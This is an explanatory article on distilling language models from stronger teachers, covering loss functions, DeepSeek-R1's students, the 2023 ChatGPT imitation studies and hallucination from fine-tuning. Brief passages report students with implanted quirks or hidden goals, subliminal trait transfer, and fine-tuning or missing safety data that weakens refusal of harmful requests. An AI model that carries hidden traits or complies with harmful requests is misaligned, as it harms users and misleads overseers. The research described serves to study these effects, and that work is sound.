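# What language models inherit from the stronger models they are distilled from: style, refusal and errors

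## How a language model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and developers distil it mainly to get a student that costs less to run. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the technique for neural networks in 2015. With language models, a developer often simply collects a strong model's answers to many thousands of prompts and trains a weaker model on them. Those answers have a tone, a layout and a level of confidence, and some of them decline the request or contain mistakes. Whether the student picks up these features along with the ability depends partly on how it is trained, and is harder to check than it seems.

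### From pretraining to an assistant

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable across an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages, books and code. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue a text in almost any style, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests.

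Developers get that behaviour from further training, commonly in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy example answers that somebody else has supplied, by raising the probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a rule that checks the final number in a maths problem, or from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

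### The loss on teacher text

Distillation on sampled text is just SFT with the teacher as the source of the example answers. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer. A student with weights $\theta$ gives token $y_t$ the probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the teacher's tokens before it. Training lowers the sum

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

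A token that the student already considers certain adds nothing to this sum, and an improbable one adds a lot.

Suppose the prompt asks in which year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the teacher answers "Certainly!" followed by 1889 in bold type. With invented but plausible probabilities for the student before training, the sum looks like this:

| Teacher's token | What it contributes | Student's probability $p$ | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Push, $1-p$ |
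|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | tone | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| ! | tone | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| start of bold | layout | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 1889 | fact | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| end of bold | layout | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The total is 8.52, and the year accounts for only 3.00 of it. The last column comes from differentiating the loss with respect to the raw score that the student assigns to the teacher's token. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the result as the student moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student rated it. The formula treats "Certainly" and "1889" the same way because it doesn't distinguish manner from content. It also doesn't distinguish true from false. If the teacher had written 1887, and the student had given that year a probability of 0.05 too, the push towards the error would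 have been just as strong.

Training on a real dataset probably favours style over facts even more. An opening like "Certainly!" can recur in thousands of answers, each of which trains the student to produce it, while a particular date may appear only once. This would fit the finding from the 2023 attempts to imitate ChatGPT that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

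### Sampled text, full probabilities and on-policy distillation

Text shows only the token that the teacher happened to produce. Behind it lay a whole distribution: perhaps 0.6 on 1889 and 0.3 on 1887. A student that sees "1889" sees no trace of that doubt. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can match all of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position, with $c_t$ for the prompt and the text so far, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for a vocabulary that both models share, as

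$$\ell(c_t) = -\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c_t)\, \log p_\theta(a \mid c_t).$$

The SFT loss is the special case in which $q$ puts all its weight on the token in the text. The two objectives agree when averaged over enough samples, but a student that gets one answer per prompt gets much less information about $q$. This can affect the odd traits a student inherits as well as its ability. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, distilled models with implanted quirks. In preliminary runs, the quirks were stronger in the student when it trained on the teacher's 20 most probable tokens at each position than when it trained on text alone. People who distil a commercial assistant through its public interface often have only the text.

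Both methods share a weakness: the student practises only on passages that the teacher wrote. Once deployed it has to continue from its own words, and an early slip can take it somewhere the training data never went. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, each token earns the reward

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t),$$

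which is negative where the student favours a token more than the teacher does. One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a small student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that opened the wrong line of reasoning. They left the wrong final answer almost alone, since that answer followed predictably from what came before.

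On-policy distillation can take much less computing time than RL. According to figures that Thinking Machines cites from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from China, it brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 74.4% on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, in 1,800 hours of processor time. RL reached 67.6% and took 17,920 hours. But on-policy distillation mostly selects among things the student might already write, whereas SFT can introduce wording the student would almost never have produced. The teacher also has to judge text unlike its own, and Song and Zheng report that its guidance can become unreliable after the student makes a mistake.

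### Three ways to build a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sort such models by their training:

- **SFT, then RL.** The model first learns the format from example traces, then improves through rewarded attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Qwen3 models belong here.
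- **RL only.** The developer skips the example traces and rewards a base model directly, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B.
- **Distillation only.** The model learns from a stronger model's traces and has no RL of its own.

The last label covers more than one training method. Yao and colleagues classify the smaller Qwen3 models as trained with SFT, while Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe Qwen3-8B as trained with both SFT on teacher text and on-policy distillation.

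### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights, along with six students, which gave outside researchers a teacher and its students to examine side by side. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the company made them. It began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applying RL to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. R1 itself then went through four stages:

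1. SFT on a few thousand reasoning traces. Human annotators had turned some of R1-Zero's traces into a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more to match.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 samples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces from the stage-2 model, which DeepSeek kept only if the answer was correct. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and drew heavily on the training data and outputs of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.
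4. RL with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and safety. The safety reward came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

The students were six existing models. DeepSeek ran SFT on them for two or three passes over the 800,000 stage-3 samples, with no other data and no RL.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
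| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

R1 scored 79.8%. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no distillation. That model scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

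According to the paper, the students' reasoning traces came from a checkpoint that had not yet been through the safety stage, not from the finished R1. The breakdown of the 800,000 samples lists maths, code, science, logic and "general" but has no heading for safety, although the general samples may include some refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no documented safety training for the students. If a student complies with a harmful request that R1 would refuse, this may simply be because of what its training data left out.

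DeepSeek partly chose the tone of the traces, so a student that sounds like R1 is partly reproducing those choices. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. For the non-reasoning samples, DeepSeek also asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting in the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this vivid style may win more trust than it deserves.

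### What a claim of inheritance needs

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before distillation and 65% afterwards, and its teacher refuses 60%, the drop may come from the teacher's answers or from the training itself, since further training of almost any kind can weaken refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even benign, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety behaviour, though less than malicious data did.

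Training on sampled answers can make a model worse even when teacher and student are the same model, so that there is no difference to inherit. In what is probably the cleanest demonstration, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own sampled answers, and its performance on a test of instruction following fell at every practical learning rate. The company's tentative explanation is that each finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the weights shift a little with each batch, and the shifts accumulate. The damage can be much larger when the data is less like the model's own output. Training on internal company documents lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same test from 85% to 45%.

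A claim of inheritance therefore needs four measurements of the trait: in the teacher, in the student before training, in the student after training, and in a control student that learned from a different teacher without the trait. The control has to share everything else, including the starting model, the prompts, the number of examples and the training settings. If $r$ is the rate at which a model shows the trait, the quantity of interest is

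$$r(\text{student of this teacher}) - r(\text{control student}),$$

and not the change from before to after. In the imagined case, a control whose teacher refuses 95% might also end at 65%. The fall would then come from the training and not from the teacher. If the control stayed near 90%, inheritance would be the better explanation.

Such controls are standard in work on subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, compared their students with ones trained on output from the same model without the trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) uses a matched no-trait teacher that generates data under the same protocol. A control can also show that a loss does come from the teacher. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing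 and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, asked versions of Qwen2.5-7B to name a favourite politician. The original model and the control student both declined about 20 to 25% of the time, while students of teachers with a political favourite declined less often. The control student had also been fine-tuned, so the drop in refusals came from something specific to those teachers' data.

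In other cases, the control shows that the student already had the trait before distillation. Prasanna and colleagues ran their whole procedure with a teacher that had no implanted quirk. For 12 of 14 quirks, the resulting student almost never described itself as having the quirk. For the other two, fostering emotional bonds with users and promoting its developer, it gave matching answers up to 16.5% of the time. The student had already given such answers 9% and 6.5% of the time before distillation, apparently because a model pressed to name a hidden goal tends to make one up.

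Released models seldom come with a control of this kind. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B keeps the starting model fixed but changes the training method, so it measures what distillation adds over RL, not what this teacher adds over another. The starting model may also be an unclean baseline, because it can have absorbed something from another company's assistant before any deliberate distillation. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

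## The 2023 experiment in imitating ChatGPT

In spring 2023, it seemed that anyone with a few hundred dollars could copy a commercial assistant. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, and developers could pay for as many answers from OpenAI's models as they wanted. Training LLaMA on those answers produced an imitation model. The term covers any model trained on a proprietary assistant's answers, whether the developer collects them through the assistant's interface or from the web.

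Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more, for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion weights, took three hours and cost under $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca's answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003, but it seemed to make up facts more often. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city had not been the capital since 1974.

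LMSYS, a group of university researchers, introduced Vicuna in a blog post later that month (*Vicuna*, 2023). They trained LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared on ShareGPT, at a cost of around $300. GPT-4 then marked each model's answers to 80 questions, with each answer marked out of 10, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's (638 against 693). This was the source of the claim that Vicuna had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality. But GPT-4 marked generously. In a separate comparison with Vicuna, it gave LLaMA 13B an average of 6.4 out of 10, even though that model had no assistant training. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging maths and code.

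The number was repeated more widely than the caveats, and many people in the industry came to believe that open models would soon catch up with commercial ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

### How the Berkeley group tested imitation

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models to imitate ChatGPT, starting from GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They also compared imitating everything ChatGPT does with imitating it on a single task.

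To imitate ChatGPT broadly, the researchers built a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix without prompting ChatGPT themselves. It combined roughly 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published corpus that pairs them with human answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. The prompts ranged from market research to the history of an invented elven capital.

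The single task was Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge about things with Wikipedia entries. The group took ten questions with short answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same form, calling the result NQ-synthetic. They trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), making one pass over the data.

About 70 crowd workers judged the broad imitations by comparing pairs of unlabelled answers to 255 new prompts, with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4, given the same task, showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The researchers had left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably. This was reasonable, but it also removed prompts on which wrong answers are relatively easy to expose.

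The students trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base model on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions or HumanEval (short programming tasks), and some did worse. Adding more data didn't help. The crowd workers' ratings also levelled off, so even by the measure that favoured imitation, there was little reason to collect more of the same data.

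A larger starting model, by contrast, steadily raised both the benchmark scores and the ratings. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, because closing the gap by broad imitation would take an "unwieldy" amount of data. They limited this conclusion to the methods of the time. They had not tried, for instance, using ChatGPT as a source of rewards for RL or choosing prompts more cleverly.

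Imitating the single task went much better. These are the percentages of Natural Questions answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-synthetic | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31, 11 points more than LLaMA 13B. Training on the 6,000 trivia questions raised LLaMA's score by 7 points, while training on the far larger broad dataset lowered it by 5.

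### Tone, layout and caution

If training on ChatGPT's answers added no knowledge to the student models, the crowd workers must have been responding to something else. Gudibande and colleagues compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on how similar a student's answer could be.

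| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

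The student model had fully matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens. Its use of lists took longer to match, but by 150 million tokens it used them almost exactly where ChatGPT did.

One pair of answers shows how this can mislead a reader. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE adjusts a model directly from the rewards its attempts earn. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is and so makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly, in an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The best imitation model used the same structure but stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers judged the whole answer inaccurate, but a reader who needed to ask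 the question would have had little besides its form to judge it by.

It is harder to say how much of this manner came from ChatGPT in particular, because the experiment had no control student trained on answers from another source. A student might pick up an authoritative tone from almost any collection of helpful replies. The lists are better evidence because the student used them on the same prompts as ChatGPT, although any competent writer would answer some prompts with a list.

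On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to provoke offensive continuations, the students became less toxic as the imitation data grew. According to Gudibande and colleagues, the students had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did, and developers could get this behaviour without paying people to write examples. Developers have since deliberately trained models on stronger models' refusals. But the same reservation applies to the toxicity result, because the comparison was with base models. A student of any polite assistant would probably have improved, and a lower toxicity score doesn't show that the students would decline the same requests as ChatGPT.

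### Why style came first

The teacher's style appears throughout the training data, while individual facts are rarely repeated. Style also carries over to new prompts. A student model that has seen a thousand numbered lists can write one on a new subject, but learning a thousand dates doesn't help it with a date it hasn't seen. Any one collection of answers also covers only a small fraction of the facts that ChatGPT could provide.

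Gudibande and colleagues make the same argument from scale. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and fine-tuning on a comparatively tiny dataset could not make up the difference. LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, while the largest imitation set had 150 million, or 0.015% as many.

The success of NQ-synthetic is probably not an exception. Its 6,000 questions can have contained few of the answers needed for the test, so the student more likely learned to state facts it already held in the short form that the test requires. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even when it contains the right name. The broad imitations may therefore have lost less knowledge than their scores suggest. The researchers attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, which may explain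 some of the drop from 20 to 15.

### Training on facts the student does not hold

Thin coverage explains why a student gains few facts. Gudibande and colleagues, following earlier writers, also suspected that imitation could do harm. If the teacher's correct answer relies on facts the student hasn't learned, raising the probability of that answer might train the student to make claims it has no basis for.

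Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put this to a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first worked out which answers the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples. From every prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, and sorted the questions accordingly:

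- **HighlyKnown:** the most probable answer was right every time.
- **MaybeKnown:** it was right some of the time.
- **WeaklyKnown:** it was never right, but a random sample sometimes was.
- **Unknown:** no answer was ever right. This covered 36% of the questions.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions from different categories, always with the correct answers, and tested it on other questions. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent both at the best stopping point (after 5 to 10 passes over the data) and after 50 passes, when it had memorised its training set.

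| Training questions | All test questions, best point | All, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, best point | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The last row is the striking one. After it had memorised true answers to questions it couldn't previously answer, the model got barely half of the facts it had once known perfectly. In mixed training sets, the harm grew in a straight line. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then

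$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

A student can therefore become less accurate by learning from a teacher that makes no mistakes. Training on the teacher's answers causes these errors, but the student does not inherit them from the teacher. Comparing the student's false statements with the teacher's would be one way to distinguish these errors from inherited ones.

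However, the harm takes time to appear. Models learn unknown facts slowly, and Gekhman and colleagues found that removing those facts from a mixed set made almost no difference when training stopped at the best point. The Berkeley student models trained on their data only once, so this mechanism probably accounts for little of their decline. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented the late damage. The model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8%.

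#### A habit of guessing, or facts that interfere

Gekhman and colleagues worked with one model, but the result has since held up on newer ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues used the same design in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), and accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with similar trends in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

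The two papers differ on the cause. In the 2024 paper, the damage had spread to different kinds of question, which suggested that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had plausible names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both sets were equally unknown to the models, so a habit of guessing should have done equal damage. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the plausible names and by at most 4 for the identifiers.

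Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store in which each subject has a key, a vector $k$ that represents it. Similar names have similar keys. Let $u_y$ be the vector for answer $y$, $\eta$ the size of a training step, and $\bar u_j$ the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. One step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

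$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece. A random identifier overlaps with almost nothing, so learning a location for it doesn't change where the model places Milan.

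This is good evidence about facts that a model had once learned, the only kind Kaplan and colleagues measured. It doesn't rule out guessing about things the model never learned, and a third experiment supports the older idea in that case. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in crowd-written conversations into single claims. They probed Qwen3-4B's base model to see which claims it could recall, then trained it on versions of the answers with different mixtures of claims it could and couldn't recall. Every version contained 302 refusals.

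| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined, of 500 | Share of claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

With unknown claims in its training answers, the student almost stopped declining to write about obscure people, although it had seen as many examples of declining. Interference can hardly explain that. Most of the harm had appeared by the halfway mark, which doesn't fit the linear trend from 2024, although the task was different. The cautious student also made fewer supported claims, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the student trained on the even mixture.

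### The replies: Orca and LIMA

One answer to the Berkeley paper was that the students had been trained on the wrong kind of reply, since ChatGPT often leaves out the steps that led to its answer. In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft published *Orca*, in which they trained LLaMA 13B on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. Their prompts asked for explanations, such as step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model roughly matched ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna. It still trailed ChatGPT on academic and professional exams.

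Orca showed that imitation could improve reasoning as well as style. But its dataset was both richer and many times larger than ShareGPT-Mix, so the comparison with Vicuna doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of quantity. The result also doesn't contradict the Berkeley group, who had allowed that a huge and varied dataset might work. Lion, another student of ChatGPT, used several rounds of training instead of one. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models (2025)* presents Lion as an improvement on earlier imitation models but reports that it still fell behind ChatGPT on intricate reasoning.

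*LIMA* appeared in the same month as the Berkeley paper and is more a parallel finding than a reply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or edited the rest, keeping the answers in one helpful style while varying the prompts widely. Crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also preferred its answers to those of the same LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

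This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Experiments on a 7B model supported this, since more varied prompts and better answers improved results but a larger number of examples alone did not. LIMA also partly supplies the control that the Berkeley study lacked. Its training answers came largely from people, yet it behaved like a capable assistant, so a student can acquire the general manner without a teacher model. Thirteen training examples of handling harmful prompts were enough for LIMA to respond safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

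The evidence is stronger for the half of the hypothesis about form. A confident style had distorted preference ratings in the Berkeley experiment, so such ratings are weak evidence about knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models learn new facts slowly better supports the half about knowledge, but they also found that fine-tuning does more than set a format. Training on MaybeKnown questions instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. The format was the same, and the model had become better at using information it already had.

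Critics have also objected that on many tasks a model keeps improving with far more training than LIMA had. Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

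$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score with the model's help. The program's length includes any training data, extra weights or prompt that it carries. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some of the tasks they tried, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, about the size of one small photograph. Getting everything out of a model that had only been through pretraining could take megabytes or even gigabytes, whereas after post-training a far shorter program reached the same score. This fits both camps: a little data goes a long way, and more can still help. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, however, so the result doesn't show that a few kilobytes can supply missing facts.

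### Stronger students and larger datasets

The 2023 verdict has held up worst on problem solving. DeepSeek's students became strong at competition mathematics through SFT alone, so imitation itself was evidently not the obstacle. They started from much stronger models than LLaMA, as the Berkeley group had recommended, and their training data, like Orca's, showed the work as well as the answer.

The old pattern is still recognisable in ordinary chat answers. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained five students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, all of which were already assistants. After plain SFT, GPT-4o's scores for the students rose by 0.5 to 3.6 points on prompts like those in training. On other collections of prompts, the gains were often smaller and some scores fell. Qwen2.5-14B,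 for example, went from 50.0 to 50.6 on prompts like those in training and from 49.1 to 48.2 on the Dolly set. It also copied GPT-5-Chat's wording more closely than a higher-scoring student did, as measured by shared short word sequences.

That better student came from a different method. Chi and colleagues trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. This beat plain SFT for every student on every set of prompts. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, refined it on nearly the same data and gained 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points over the undistilled students. They also worked out what an ideal discriminator rewards. If $\tau(y \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and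 $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the student answers used for comparison, the reward is

$$\log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. The ratio is high for whatever the teacher writes and the student doesn't, be it a correct date or a favourite turn of phrase. This method, too, has no built-in preference for content.

These scores also don't show which of the two the students acquired. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before any distillation and 52.1 after distillation with the discriminator, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. A measure that places so small a model within two points of its teacher before distillation and above it afterward has much the same weakness as Vicuna's 90%.

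Factual tests are more informative, and on them the 2023 finding has largely held up. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 of the original Alpaca examples. Its rate of preferred answers on a chat benchmark rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on a held-out set of facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The same kind of data therefore still improved the model's style and lost it some knowledge, even with a base model more than a year newer than LLaMA. They avoided this loss by adding a penalty for departing from the model's own earlier predictions, which raised chat preference to 52.3% and factual accuracy to 85.2%.

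A larger dataset didn't solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B after SFT on 3,468 crowd-written conversations with the same model after SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger public mixture. With the larger set, the model followed instructions exactly on 71.7% of prompts, up from 57.5%, but only 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% for the small set. Alibaba's finished version of the model reached 60.5%, partly because it declined to write about 243 of the 500 people. Its training differed in too many ways to say which of them mattered. Assistant training may also still impair recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (October 2026), Khalil and Mourad asked for complete lists of facts about a subject, and a base model scored 0.68 while its assistant version scored 0.57. The two models also received different kinds of prompt,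 although Khalil and Mourad attribute the loss to the weights.

Fine-tuning can still teach new facts if the data is built for it, which conversations collected from the web are not. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights? (2026)* compares repeating one statement of a fact with presenting the fact in varied forms when training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After repetition, the models often got an answer approximately right, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Training on varied forms gave higher strict accuracy on questions that required the model to apply the fact or combine it with others.

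## What students copy from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces

Like their teacher, students of DeepSeek-R1 restate the problem, try an approach, write "Wait" and check their work. They also solve many more competition problems than the models they started from. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT had copied its style without gaining its knowledge, so researchers asked whether students of reasoning models learn to reason or only copy the style of reasoning. Several groups tested this by damaging the training traces in different ways and measuring how much each kind of damage hurt the student's performance.

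### Shuffled steps and random digits

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 unaltered R1 traces, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. They then took 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model that uses many of the same phrases as R1, and altered them in various ways. They trained the same starting model on each version and averaged its scores over four maths benchmarks.

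| Training traces | Average score | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 | 13.3 |
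| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Differences of two or three points mean little here. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and removing 20% of the keywords apparently did more harm than removing all of them (62.3 against 63.0). But shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, an effect far too large to be noise.

The student trained on shuffled steps wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,000 for the student trained on intact traces, and used the keywords more often (210 times per answer against 143). More than 92% of the answers from students trained on shuffled traces opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These students had learned the style of reasoning, but it didn't help them. Evidently, the steps also have to follow from one another.

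Training on truncated reasoning can be worse than training on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a web-browsing student completed 41.5% of its tasks after training on full reasoning traces, 33.6% after training without them, and 26.8% after training on traces with each block of reasoning cut off at 250 characters.

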